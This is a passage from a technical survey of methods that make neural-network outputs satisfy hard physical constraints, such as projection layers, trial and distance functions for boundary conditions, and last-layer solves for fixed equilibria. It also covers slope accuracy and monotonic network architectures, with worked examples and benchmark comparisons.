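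Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns a. Since a always lies on the flat part, the equations hold up to rounding, but the inequalities hold only approximately. Grontas and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the true nearest point if some point satisfies the constraints with some margin.

Πnet computes the backward pass by implicitly differentiating the condition that another round would leave s unchanged. The resulting linear system can be large and may not have a unique solution, so a second iterative method solves it approximately. Each step of this method takes about as much computation as a forward round.

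Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on the optimisation problems from the DC3 work, with a non-convex objective. Each problem in the small set had 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and each in the large set had 1,000, 500 and 500. They counted a problem as solved if no constraint was off by more than 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Πnet met both thresholds comfortably after 50 passes through the training data. After 1,000 passes, DC3 missed the objective threshold on both sets and the constraint threshold on the large set. DC3's training diverged on the large set with its default settings, and it learned only after Grontas and colleagues reduced the correction's step size to 10⁻⁸. DC3 was slightly faster at prediction.

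The cost result agrees with the HardNet test on small problems, where DC3 would also have missed the 5% threshold and HardNet's closed formula would have met it.

A third network used JAXopt, a general solver that runs on graphics processors, as its projection layer. It did better than DC3 and worse than Πnet. The comparison is uneven because Grontas and colleagues trained it for only 12 passes to save time, though this still took about 14 hours on the large set. On the small set they also tried Agrawal's layer, which runs only on ordinary processors. It took about 10 minutes to train for 25 passes, while Πnet took 28 seconds on the same type of hardware and 4 seconds on a graphics processor. The answers were almost equally good, so Πnet's speed advantage came from exploiting the special structure of the nearest-point problem.

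### Newton's correction for curved equations

Suppose two outputs must satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1 and the raw output is (2, 0). The left side is then 4, which is 3 too high. Its rate of change at this point is 4 per unit of y₁ and 0 per unit of y₂. If these rates stayed constant, lowering y₁ by 3/4 would fix the violation, so the first correction gives y₁ = 1.25.

The rate does not stay constant, so 1.25² is still 0.5625 too high. At 1.25 the rate is 2.5, so the next correction is 0.5625/2.5 = 0.225, which gives 1.025, and the one after that gives 1.0003. The violation falls from 3 to 0.56, 0.05 and 0.0006, shrinking by a larger factor each round. Each round uses the formula for projecting onto one linear equation, whose coefficients are the slopes of the constraint at the current point.

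The number of rounds depends on the starting point. From (0.01, 0), near the centre, the rate is only 0.02, so the first correction overshoots to about 50, and getting back to 1.01 takes seven more rounds. At the centre, the rate is zero and the formula fails.

In *ENFORCE*, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) attach this correction to the end of a network. Their layer handles any equations with continuous slopes, as long as there are fewer equations than outputs, and repeats the correction until the violation is below a chosen tolerance. It computes the slopes by automatic differentiation through only the constraint, not the whole network. Each round also solves a linear system with one row per equation, which they expect to take little compute below about 1,000 equations. An accurate network's output starts close to the curve, so it needs fewer rounds.

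On the circle, every correction points toward or away from the centre, so the rounds end at the nearest point. On a less symmetric curve, they end at a point on the curve that is usually close to the nearest one but not exactly the same.

Iftakher and colleagues aim for the nearest point itself. Their network, KKT-HardNet, applies Newton's method to the full KKT conditions, which requires second derivatives of the constraints and a larger system of equations. It also handles inequalities. Each one gets a slack s, the room left before the limit, and a push μ, and the KKT conditions require that neither is negative and at least one is zero. A single equation expresses this:

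μ + s − √(μ² + s²) = 0

When μ = 3 and s = 0, the left side is 0, as it should be. When μ = 3 and s = 4, the limit has an effect even though it has not been reached, and the left side is 2.

Iftakher and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated distillation column that separates two refrigerants. Six equations linked the nine outputs, including mass balances that contain products of flows and concentrations. The average violation was 0.24 for a plain network, 0.025 for one with a penalty, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for KKT-HardNet. But KKT-HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the plain network.

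A network that fits the data almost perfectly but still violates the equations suggests that the data violate them too. Iftakher and colleagues allow for this possibility in general terms. In one test, they enforced only the four equations that are linear in the outputs, which the simulated data satisfied to about a billionth. The constrained network had an error of 0.00015, compared with 0.00019 for the plain one. Enforcing equations that the data did not satisfy apparently made the fit worse.

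In another of their examples, the network learns y = x² for x between 1 and 2 while obeying y ≤ x, which the true function breaks everywhere above x = 1. KKT-HardNet obeyed the limit, and its error rose from 0.03 to 0.99. The best fit that the limit allows, y = x, has an average squared error of 1.03 over this range, so the layer did about as well as it could.

### Linearising in advance

Mohammadi and colleagues avoid repeated rounds with a network called PL-KKT-hPINN. Before training, they divide the range of the inputs into regions, and in each region they replace the curved equation with a linear one, using the slopes at one of the training points. Each prediction then needs only the closed formula for the region that contains the input.

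Suppose two outputs must satisfy y₁y₂ = x, and one region has its reference point at x = 4 with both outputs equal to 2. The linear version is 2y₁ + 2y₂ = x + 4. At x = 5, the outputs must then add up to 4.5. If they are equal, each is 2.25 and their product is 5.0625, which violates the original equation by 0.0625. At x = 4.5, half as far from the reference point, the same calculation gives a violation of 0.0156, a quarter as much.

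The guarantee therefore covers the linear equation, and how far predictions violate the real equation depends on how narrow the regions are. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a reactor in which two chemicals combine into a third. With 30 regions for one input, or 21 for two, the prediction error was about the same as a plain network's, and the violation was several orders of magnitude smaller. With only two regions, performance was much worse. Violations were larger when temperature was an input, because reaction rates depend on it exponentially and the linear approximations lose accuracy faster. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of regions, which multiplies with each additional input, so the method suits surrogates with few inputs.

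### Damped steps for curved inequalities

In April 2026 Min and Azizan, with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, published HardNet++, which handles curved equations and inequalities together. In each round it linearises every constraint at the current point and applies a modified HardNet formula:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here r lists the violations, J is the Jacobian of the constraints with respect to the outputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is a positive number. Without ε, the formula would hold every satisfied quantity at its current value while it repaired the others. That works for flat limits, but with curved ones the point can get stuck, because reaching the feasible set may require changing a satisfied quantity a little. The ε term, called damping, permits such changes and makes the matrix invertible even when there are more constraints than outputs.

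Damping slows convergence in the final rounds. On the circle with ε = 0.3, the first correction moves (2, 0) to about (1.26, 0), almost the same point as without damping. Close to the circle, each damped correction divides the remaining error by about 14, whereas Newton's correction roughly squares it.

The test problem was to plan ten steps ahead for a simulated vehicle that must pass an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. HardNet++ ran 500 rounds per prediction. Over 100 starting positions, the objective value of its plans (lower is better) was on average 1.4% higher than a conventional solver's, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalised network. Its largest violation of the obstacle limit was 0.006, compared with 0.066 for DC3. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly through completion, while HardNet++ violated one of them by up to 0.058.

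Each round builds and solves a linear system, which takes more computation as the number of constraints grows. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) reduces this work by leaving out the inequalities that are far from their limits. The paper tests this on a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points. The neural network must choose 344 quantities, such as generator outputs and voltages, under 835 constraints. Of these constraints, 372 limit the flow through a line, and the layer kept an average of 21.5 of them per round.

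With 100 rounds, the screened layer took 6.1 milliseconds per case, compared with 34.4 for the unscreened layer with 500 rounds. Its costs were 0.18% above a conventional solver's, and its violations were about as small as the 500-round version's. The solver took 11.4 seconds, but it handled the cases one at a time on an ordinary processor, while the networks handled 200 at once on a graphics processor.

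Screening mainly reduces the number of rounds, because the layer no longer has to control hundreds of quantities that are unlikely to break their constraints. Smaller linear systems explain little of this gain, since the unscreened layer took only 7.5 milliseconds for 100 rounds. Its answers after those rounds still broke the constraints, which made them look 2.9% cheaper than the solver's.

With screening, the corrected output for an input can depend slightly on which other inputs are in the same batch. To process the inputs together, the layer keeps every limit that matters for at least one of them.

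### Cones

If a finger presses on an object with a force of 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, it can hold the object against a sideways force of up to 5 newtons. For any pressing force, the length of the sideways force vector can be at most half the pressing force. This is a second-order cone constraint, which limits the length of a vector to an amount that varies linearly with the outputs.

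*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) enforces many such constraints without a general solver. Suppose the sideways force can be at most half the pressing force, and the raw output has 10 for each. The limit on the sideways force is then 5. The layer averages the sideways force and its limit, and sets both to the result, 7.5. The sideways force shrinks to 7.5 without changing direction, and the pressing force rises to 15. If the limit is negative and at least as large in size as the sideways force, the layer sets both to zero.

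In some problems the outputs cannot move the vector and its limit independently, so this formula no longer applies. The nearest-point problem then reduces to one equation in one unknown, which Newton's method solves. Oh and colleagues convert any approximate solution into a point on the boundary of the permitted region. Stopping early therefore makes the correction less accurate but never breaks the constraint, whereas a layer like Πnet returns an output that violates the constraint if it stops early. The method requires separable constraints, meaning that correcting one leaves the layer free to correct the others. Four fingers with separate forces satisfy this, but limits that must be met by adjusting the same outputs generally do not.

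On a task with four contact forces, the largest violation was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ newtons, which is rounding error. The layer took 0.18 milliseconds for 4,096 cases, while the faster of two conventional solvers took 2,052 milliseconds. The solvers matched the required total force and torque almost perfectly, while SOC-Net had a mean squared error of 0.0026, slightly worse than the penalised network's 0.0023.

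Oh and colleagues also steered a simulated aircraft around an obstacle under uncertain controls. SOC-Net met the safety condition on every flight. Πnet with 100 rounds broke it on 68% of flights, but this count includes relative violations as small as 10⁻⁹, and the largest was 0.006. Both layers reached the same objective value, as did HardNet-Cvx, which calls a general solver. HardNet-Cvx took 21.6 milliseconds per batch, compared with 3.2 for Πnet and 1.0 for SOC-Net.

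### Comparing the layers

| Layer | Constraints | What holds exactly, up to rounding | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet | Linear equations and inequalities | Nothing beyond the solver's tolerance | A complete solve |
| DC3 | Equations and inequalities, flat or curved | Equations, if completion solves them exactly | Completion and about ten gradient steps |
| Πnet | Convex | Linear equations; inequalities are close | A fixed number of cheap rounds |
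| ENFORCE | Curved equations | Nothing beyond the chosen tolerance | A linear system per round, usually few rounds |
| KKT-HardNet | Curved equations and inequalities | Nothing beyond the chosen tolerance | A larger linear system per round, up to 30 to 100 rounds |
| HardNet++ | Curved equations and inequalities | Nothing; violations shrink with each round | A linear system per round, 100 to 500 rounds |
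| PL-KKT-hPINN | Curved equations | The linear version of each equation | One formula per region |
| SOC-Net | Separable second-order cones | Everything | A formula or one scalar equation per cone |

### What changes without convexity

OptNet, Πnet and SOC-Net rely on a convex feasible set. Such a set has exactly one point nearest to any raw output, and that point moves continuously as the raw output changes, though its path may have kinks. Πnet's convergence proof also depends on convexity. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan paths for fleets of vehicles, with up to about 9,000 variables and constraints in one test. They left out the collision-avoidance constraint because it is not convex.

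In the circle example, the feasible set is only the curve, so a straight line between two of its points leaves the set. The KKT conditions for projecting the raw output (2, 0) hold at the nearest point, (1, 0), but also at the farthest, (−1, 0). KKT-HardNet can therefore return a point that satisfies every constraint but is far from what the network predicted. Iftakher and colleagues accept this because guaranteeing the nearest point would require a global search at every prediction.

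Moving an output to the nearest permitted point never increases its error when the constraints are linear equations, but it can when the permitted points form a curve. Suppose they form the unit circle and the right answer is (−1, 0). If the raw output is (0.1, 0), the correction moves it to (1, 0) and the error grows from 1.1 to 2. The correction would move a raw output of (−0.1, 0) to (−1, 0) instead, so a tiny change in the input can make the surrogate's output jump across the circle. An accurate network rarely has these problems, because its raw outputs are already near the right part of the curve.

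HardNet++ replaces convexity with other assumptions. Its violations shrink by at least a fixed factor per round if the constraints' slopes are bounded, the damping is strong enough, and the total violation has a steep enough slope wherever it is not zero. The last condition fails at the centre of the circle, where all the slopes are zero. The layer would never move from there, although a small step in any direction would reduce the violation. These assumptions are hard to check for a large engineering model and, according to Goertzen and colleagues, do not directly cover the power-grid problem. The evidence that the layer works on the grid therefore comes from the test on 200 unseen cases.

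## How can values and slopes be fixed at chosen points?

The layers described so far correct each output separately, using the constraints at that input. They are unsuitable for conditions known only at particular inputs, such as the zero deflection of a beam at its clamped end. A projection layer could set the output to zero at the end itself, but it would leave nearby outputs unchanged, so the curve would jump. It also cannot fix a slope, because a slope depends on neighbouring outputs. A designer therefore has to make the condition shape the whole function, either by building it into a formula around the network or by solving for some of the network's weights.

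### Trial functions

A trial function is a formula that contains a network and meets the conditions whatever the network returns. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (1998), used such formulas to solve differential equations. Suppose a curve must start at 0 with zero slope and reach 1 at x = 1. One suitable formula is

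u(x) = x² + x²(1 − x)·N(x)

where N is the network. At x = 0 both terms are zero, so u(0) = 0. At x = 1 the first term is 1 and the factor 1 − x removes the second, so u(1) = 1. The product rule gives the slope,

u′(x) = 2x + (2x − 3x²)·N(x) + x²(1 − x)·N′(x)

and every term contains a factor x, so u′(0) = 0. The only requirement is that N and N′ are finite.

The general form is

u(x) = g(x) + φ(x)·N(x)

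where g is any function that satisfies the conditions and φ is zero on the boundary. The boundary term disappears from the training loss, and with it the penalty weight λ. In a PINN, only the differential equation remains to be learned.

Lagaris and colleagues tested this on equations over a square, using a network with 10 hidden units and 100 training points. On one of them, the largest error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷, both at the training points and at 900 others. A conventional finite-element solver with 1,369 unknowns was more accurate at its own grid points (2 × 10⁻⁸) but less accurate between them (1.5 × 10⁻⁵).

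The formula does not constrain the curve between the chosen points. If the network in the first example returned 100 at x = 0.5, the curve would pass through 12.75 on its way from 0 to 1. The equation or the data must determine the rest of the curve.

A poorly chosen φ can also make the target hard to learn. The curve x^1.5 satisfies all three conditions, but the factor x² in φ shrinks faster than the curve near zero. To reproduce the curve, the network would have to return about 99 at x = 0.0001, and its output would have to grow without limit as x approaches zero.

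### Why slopes need more than values

If the factor is φ(x) = x, the slope of φN at zero is N(0), so the network can still change it. If φ(x) = x², the slope is 2x·N + x²·N′, which is zero at x = 0. To keep the slope at zero on the boundary, both the factor and its slope must be zero there. For a clamped plate, whose edge can neither move nor tilt, the trial function is therefore φ²N.

Squaring the factor fixes the value as well as the slope, which is too much for an insulated wall, where the slope is zero but nobody knows the temperature. To fix only the slope, the designer can subtract the network's own slope at the wall and add the required one, s:

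u(x) = N(x) + x·(s − N′(0))

At x = 0 the value is N(0), which is unconstrained, and the slope is N′(0) + (s − N′(0)) = s.

Lagaris and colleagues handled mixed conditions in a similar way. If u must be zero at x = 0 and have zero slope at x = 1, one can use

u(x) = x·[N(x) − N(1) − N′(1)]

At x = 1 the bracket equals −N′(1) and its slope is N′(1), so the two cancel. In two dimensions, the correction uses the normal derivative, which is the slope perpendicular to the edge.

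On curved walls it is easier to use the network's slope at the current point instead, as in u(x) = N(x) − x·N′(x) + s·x, whose slope at the wall is again s. But this formula contains a derivative of the network, so an equation with second derivatives needs the network's third derivatives. Rucker and Erickson (2026), in *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems*, had this problem when simulating elastic waves in a solid with prescribed forces on its surface. They rewrote the equations in terms of velocity and stress, which lowers the order of the derivatives, and the networks became more accurate. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) avoids the extra derivative by building in the boundary values exactly and enforcing the slope conditions with a penalty.

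### Distance functions for awkward shapes

On the interval [0, 1], x(1 − x) is an obvious choice for φ. For an L-shaped plate, *Exact imposition of boundary conditions with distance functions* (Sukumar and Srivastava, 2021) uses a smooth function that behaves like the distance to the boundary. It is zero on the boundary, positive inside, and rises with a slope of 1 moving inwards.

The exact distance is usually unsuitable because it has kinks wherever two boundary points are equally near. On a disk of radius R it is R − r, where r is the distance from the centre. This is a cone, and its second derivatives are infinite at the tip. The smooth alternative is

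φ = (R² − r²) / (2R)

which is also zero at the edge with an inward slope of 1, but has no tip. For a polygon, they compute an approximate distance to each side and combine the results:

φ = 1 / (1/φ₁ + 1/φ₂ + …)

If any of the distances is zero, φ is zero. They drew such a function for an outline of Bhutan with 291 corners.

When the sides have different prescribed values, the known part g can be an average of those values weighted by inverse distance. If a point is 0.1 from a side held at 20 degrees and 0.4 from a side held at 80 degrees, the sides get weights of 10 and 2.5, so g is 32 degrees. A side with a prescribed slope needs to be weighted by inverse squared distance, because otherwise the averaging would change the slope there.

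The second derivatives of the combined distance φ grow without bound near corners. Near the corner of a square, φ is approximately xy/(x + y). The heat equation contains the sum of the second derivatives in x and y, which for this φ is −1/(2x) on the diagonal x = y. The sum is −50 at a distance of 0.01 from each side and −500 at 0.001, so a few training points near the corner can dominate the loss. Sukumar and Srivastava kept their training points at least 0.01 from the sides. Another remedy is to minimise an energy that involves only first derivatives, which stay bounded.

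Multiplying the distances instead of combining them keeps the second derivatives bounded, but the product becomes very small near corners. On a unit square it is 28 times smaller at (0.05, 0.05) than at the centre, while the combined distance is only about 5 times smaller. The network has to output correspondingly large values there to have any effect.

### The theory of functional connections

The aerospace engineer Daniele Mortari introduced a different construction in 2017, now known as the theory of functional connections. It starts with an unrestricted function and adds just enough correction terms to meet the conditions. For the first example in this section, one adds a constant, a multiple of x and a multiple of x², and solves for the three coefficients:

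u(x) = N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)·x + [1 − N(1) + N(0) + N′(0)]·x²

At x = 0, the value is N(0) − N(0) = 0 and the slope is N′(0) − N′(0) = 0. At x = 1, all the terms cancel except the 1.

If N already satisfies the conditions, all the corrections are zero. The formula can therefore produce every function that satisfies them, including x^1.5, without needing huge outputs from the network. It also handles conditions that link several points. For example, u(x) = N(x) + x·(N(0) − N(1)) has the same value at x = 0 and x = 1.

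Each prediction needs the network's output at the boundary as well as at the input. With values prescribed at both ends of every axis, the formula for a box in d dimensions has 3^d terms, which is 9 for a square and 81 for a box in three space dimensions plus time. The construction also requires straight edges, so a curved region first has to be mapped onto a box.

### Exact and penalised boundaries compared

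Sukumar and Srivastava solved a heat problem on a square with both approaches. The exact version was about ten times more accurate, although the penalised network reached an equal or lower training loss. The penalised network satisfied the equation well, but its errors were largest at the boundary. The equation and boundary terms had equal weights, and increasing the boundary weight improved the result. On a beam clamped at both ends, the penalty matched the exact method only when the boundary weight was 10,000 times that of the interior term.

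*A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (2026) also found clearly larger errors with penalties under identical training settings, but notes that these runs do not show the best results penalties can achieve.

The choice of φ can matter more than the choice between exact and penalised constraints. In *Enforcing Dirichlet boundary conditions in physics-informed neural networks*, Berrone, Canuto and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on a square with a square hole, a domain whose boundary has eight sides. They used a variant of the PINN that tests the equation on average over mesh cells. The table shows how fast the error fell as the mesh became finer. A rate of 4 means that halving the cell width divides the error by 16.

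| Method | Rate, simple solution | Rate, oscillating solution |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1,000 | 4.04 | 3.66 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 3.99 | 2.05 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.42 | 0.01 |
| Exact, combined distance | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| Exact, product of distances | 4.06 | 2.36 |

On the oscillating solution, the product of distances met the boundary values exactly but did worse than a well-chosen penalty. Its error fell only after Berrone and colleagues switched from Adam to a second-order method.

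In Rucker and Erickson's wave simulations, networks that enforced every boundary condition with penalties were the most accurate but took the longest to train. Networks that enforced them all exactly trained fastest but were the least accurate.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that steep solutions are another difficulty. Suppose the true curve is almost zero until x = 0.9 and then rises to 1 like e^(−50(1 − x)). With the trial function x + x(1 − x)·N(x), the network must return about −2 in the middle of the interval and −49 at the right end, although the curve stays between 0 and 1. This can slow training. Sukumar and Srivastava nevertheless solved a problem that has this solution, with an error of about 0.001.

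### Solving for the last layer

The other approach leaves the formula alone and changes the weights. A network's output is usually a weighted sum of the numbers from its last hidden layer, the features:

u(x) = a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + … + aₘsₘ(x)

The network's slope is a₁s₁′(x) + … + aₘsₘ′(x), with the same weights as its output. Higher derivatives have the same form. A required value or slope at a given point is therefore a linear equation in the last-layer weights, even though the network is a nonlinear function of x.

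Let S be a matrix with one column for each requirement, holding the features at that point or their slopes, and let y list the required numbers. The weights a must satisfy Sᵀa = y. Training supplies weights w that generally do not. As in the projection of an output onto a linear equation, the smallest correction follows the coefficients, so it is a combination of the columns of S, and a = w + Sk for some list of numbers k. Putting this into the equation gives

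Sᵀw + SᵀS·k = y

and solving for k gives

a = w + S(SᵀS)⁻¹(y − Sᵀw)

For example, suppose the features at a point are (1, 2, 2), the weights are (1, 1, 0), and the output there must be 0. The current output is 3 and SᵀS is 9, so the correction is −3/9 times (1, 2, 2). The new weights are (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), which give 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 0. The output at a neighbouring point with features (1, 2, 1) also changes, from 3 to 2/3. The whole curve shifts without a jump.

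The features change during training, so the program has to recompute the weights at every step. This requires running the network once at each chosen point and solving a small linear system. After training, the program computes the weights one last time, and predictions then take no longer than those of an ordinary network.

The method needs at least as many features as requirements, and the columns of S must be independent. If two chosen points are very close together, their columns are almost the same and the corrections can become very large. The activation matters too. *Neural Fields in Visual Computing and Beyond* (2021) notes that the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero, so a requirement on a second derivative adds a column of zeros to S, and no choice of last weights can meet it.

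Fangcheng Zhong and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 for neural fields, networks that map a position in space to a quantity such as the distance to a surface. Their constraints can involve derivatives of any order. In a scan of an object, each measured point could fix one value and three slopes, since the surface passes through the point and faces a known direction. With 10,000 points, that makes 40,000 equations and a matrix SᵀS with 1.6 billion entries, so memory and the accuracy of the linear solve become limits.

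### Exact equilibria in learned dynamics

*Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the last-layer solve to networks that learn how a system changes over time. The network takes the system's current state and returns its rate of change. That rate is zero at an equilibrium, and scientists often know where the equilibria are before they know the rest of the dynamics.

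Requiring a network to take exact values at chosen points does not reduce its approximation power. For any continuous function with those values on a closed, bounded range of inputs, an ordinary network can come within δ of the function everywhere, so it misses the required values by less than δ. Adding one hidden unit per chosen point allows correction functions that each equal 1 at their own point and 0 at the others. Adding these functions to the network, each scaled by the miss at its point, corrects the values and changes the output by at most δΛ, where Λ is the maximum, over the range, of the sum of the correction functions' absolute values. The final error is below δ(1 + Λ), which can be made as small as desired. If Λ is 3, for example, an ordinary network within 0.0025 of the function gives a constrained one within 0.01. The theorem covers values but not slopes.

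The main test was a model of two competing species with populations x and y, which change at rates x(3 − x) − 2xy and y(2 − y) − xy. It has four equilibria, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1). The table compares networks that each used 10,000 samples, a fifth of them for validation. The last column is the error in the predicted populations after 30 units of time.

| Network | Error over the whole range | Largest rate at a true equilibrium | Error at time 30 |
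|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibria | 0.0006 | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| No constraint | 0.0029 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Penalty | 0.0027 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| Equilibria added to the data | 0.0030 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |

The 0.000003 is rounding error in single precision. The other networks settled at slightly displaced equilibria, so their long-run errors did not go to zero. With only 200 samples, all four had similar errors over the whole range, but the constrained network was still far more accurate at time 30. The unconstrained network could have represented everything the constrained one did, so the difference came from training.

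Pacifico and colleagues also trained networks on observed paths instead of rates. The paths move away from (0, 0), and only 0.02% of the observations were near it. In ten runs, the unconstrained network never had an equilibrium close to that point. The penalised network had one, but in nine runs it was of the wrong type. For example, it attracted the populations in some direction where the true equilibrium repels them. The constrained network's equilibrium was of the right type in all ten runs.

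The method did not guarantee its type, however, because the type depends on the slopes of the rates, and the method fixed only the rates' values. Someone who knew those slopes could add them to S as requirements. Even then, the constrained network could have a fifth equilibrium between the chosen four.

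## How can slopes be controlled at every input?

Solving for the last layer gives a network the right slope at chosen points, but its slope anywhere else still depends on training. Many slope conditions must hold at every input, such as the rule for the loaded beam or the rule that a flow of water must not create water. Training on accurate values does not guarantee that the network meets these conditions.

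### Accurate values, inaccurate slopes

A plain network trained on the quadratic Y² − x₁Y + x₂ = 0 predicted the two roots almost perfectly but one of their four slopes very badly. Golder and colleagues also trained a PINN on this problem, with a penalty for violating y₁ + y₂ = x₁ and y₁y₂ = x₂. The table gives R² for the first root and all four slopes.

| Network | y₁ | ∂y₁/∂x₁ | ∂y₁/∂x₂ | ∂y₂/∂x₁ | ∂y₂/∂x₂ |
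|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.998 | −4.12 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PINN | 0.999 | −1.37 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Hard constraints on the values | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a constant equal to the average. An R² of −4.12 therefore means that the plain network's squared error was 5.12 times the constant's. The constant is accurate in this test because the true slope, ∂y₁/∂x₁, changes by only 0.17 over the whole range of inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly, the slope's standard deviation is about 0.035, so the plain network's typical slope error was about 0.08. That error is small in absolute terms, but it is more than twice the slope's typical variation, so the network had learned nothing useful about how the slope changes.

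The hard-constrained network gets the slopes right because its two equations hold at every input, so they can be differentiated. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the slopes of the two roots with respect to x₁, this gives

s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₁y₂ + s₂y₁ = 0

and therefore s₁ = y₁/(y₁ − y₂). If the roots are 3 and 0.3, s₁ must be 1.11.

Slopes are harder to learn than values because a small ripple can be steep. Suppose a network's error is 0.001·sin(100x). The values are off by at most 0.001, but the slope is off by up to 0.1 and the second derivative by up to 10. The maximum slope error here is the square root of the product of the other two maximum errors, √(0.001 × 10) = 0.1.

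Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) show in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* that this product is an upper limit on the average slope error, apart from effects at the edges of the range. They fitted 120 physics equations with three kinds of model, and in 356 of the 360 fits the slope error was within a factor of two of the limit. More accurate values therefore improve the slopes only if the network does not add false curvature. Ordinary networks trained with Adam were too curved by more than 10% on 25 of the 120 equations, and by a factor of 3.3 in the worst case.

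Their own model, NestyNet, adds up smooth hinges, a·ln(1 + e^(kx+b)), in one or two layers. Its slopes have simple formulas, and it is trained with an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss. The median improvement over an ordinary network with two layers of 64 units was a factor of 2,100 for values, 1,400 for slopes and 780 for second derivatives. Training the ordinary network further with L-BFGS cut these factors to 540, 450 and 250. On one equation with three inputs, a well-tuned Gaussian process was about as accurate as NestyNet, with slope errors of 0.25% against 0.31%, though the Gaussian process's memory use grows with the square of the number of data points.

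The same limit on slope errors is a reason to choose the smallest model that still fits the values. Ibata and colleagues tried this on 500,000 simulated stars, calculating the pull of a galaxy's disc from a ratio of two slopes. A model with only four hinges recovered the pull to within about 1.5% of its typical size.

Accurate slopes matter wherever a later calculation uses them. In molecular simulations, for example, they reduce the energy drift that wrong forces cause. But a network whose slopes are accurate on average can still have a slope with the wrong sign at some input, and preventing that requires a restriction on the network itself.

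### Outputs that never fall

The simplest restriction is on the signs of the weights. If no weight is negative and every activation function is non-decreasing, raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum or activation in the first layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output cannot fall either. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, gives a formal proof. The biases can have any sign, since they only shift the sums.

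To keep the weights non-negative during training, the program stores an unrestricted number r and uses |r| or r² as the weight, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust r freely. If the output has to fall as an input rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input. Inputs with no required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as all later layers have non-negative weights.

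With ReLU, however, such a network can only produce convex functions, which curve upwards or run straight. ReLU itself is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or applying a rising convex function to a convex one, gives another convex function. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) illustrates the problem with y = x³ between −1 and 1, which always rises but curves downwards for negative x. The paper's constrained ReLU network failed to fit the downward-curving half, and going from 2 to 32 hidden units hardly helped.

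Adding more units would not have helped, because a convex curve never lies above the straight line between two of its points. The line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) passes through −0.5 at x = −0.5, but x³ is −0.125 there. If a convex curve is within ε of x³ at x = −1, −0.5 and 0, then at x = −0.5 the curve is at least −0.125 − ε, and the line between its points at −1 and 0 is at most −0.5 + ε. The curve can't be above that line, so ε must be at least 0.1875.

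An old remedy is to use a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, which is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. But sigmoids have tiny gradients when their inputs are far from zero, and a network of sigmoids levels off outside the training data, so it cannot continue a rising trend.

Runje and Shankaranarayana instead divide the units of each layer among three activations. With ReLU as the starting point, these are

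max(0, z), min(0, z), and z clipped to lie between −1 and 1

The second activation function curves downwards, the third curves upwards in one part and downwards in another, and none of the three ever falls. The resulting networks can provably approximate, on a closed and bounded range, every continuous function that never falls. The proof may need as many layers as there are inputs, but a few layers worked well in practice.

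Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that four layers are always enough and that the clipped activation is unnecessary. It suffices to alternate max(0, z) and min(0, z) from layer to layer, because two such layers can make a step:

max(0, min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1)

At α = 10 this function is 0 below x = −0.05 and 1 above x = 0.05, and a larger α makes it steeper. The proof combines steps into a staircase. If the data values in rising order are 2, 5 and 6, the last layer starts at 2, adds 3 once the input passes the second level, and adds 1 once it passes the third. Each weight is the rise from one value to the next, so it is never negative.

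The alternation can also come from the weights. If two successive layers have only non-positive weights, the first reverses the direction of change and the second restores it. The ReLU between them acts on values with their signs flipped, which has the same effect as min(0, z). So a four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights can approximate any non-decreasing function, while a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions.

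It can be hard to start training such a network. If the inputs are positive and the biases zero, every sum in the first layer is negative, so every ReLU returns zero and no gradient gets through. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights have either sign, multiplying σ(z) by the positive weights and σ(−z) by the negative ones. Both products rise with z, because σ(−z) falls as z rises and multiplying by a negative weight reverses the direction.

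They compared this layer with other designs on five standard data sets, most of them about people rather than physics. When predicting cars' fuel economy from seven features, it had a mean squared error of 7.3, against 8.4 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's design and 10.3 for non-negative weights with sigmoids. Two other recent designs scored 7.4 and 7.6, but these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The curve-fitting test by Wiedemann and colleagues is clearer evidence. In that test, a network that rises by construction beat every soft method.

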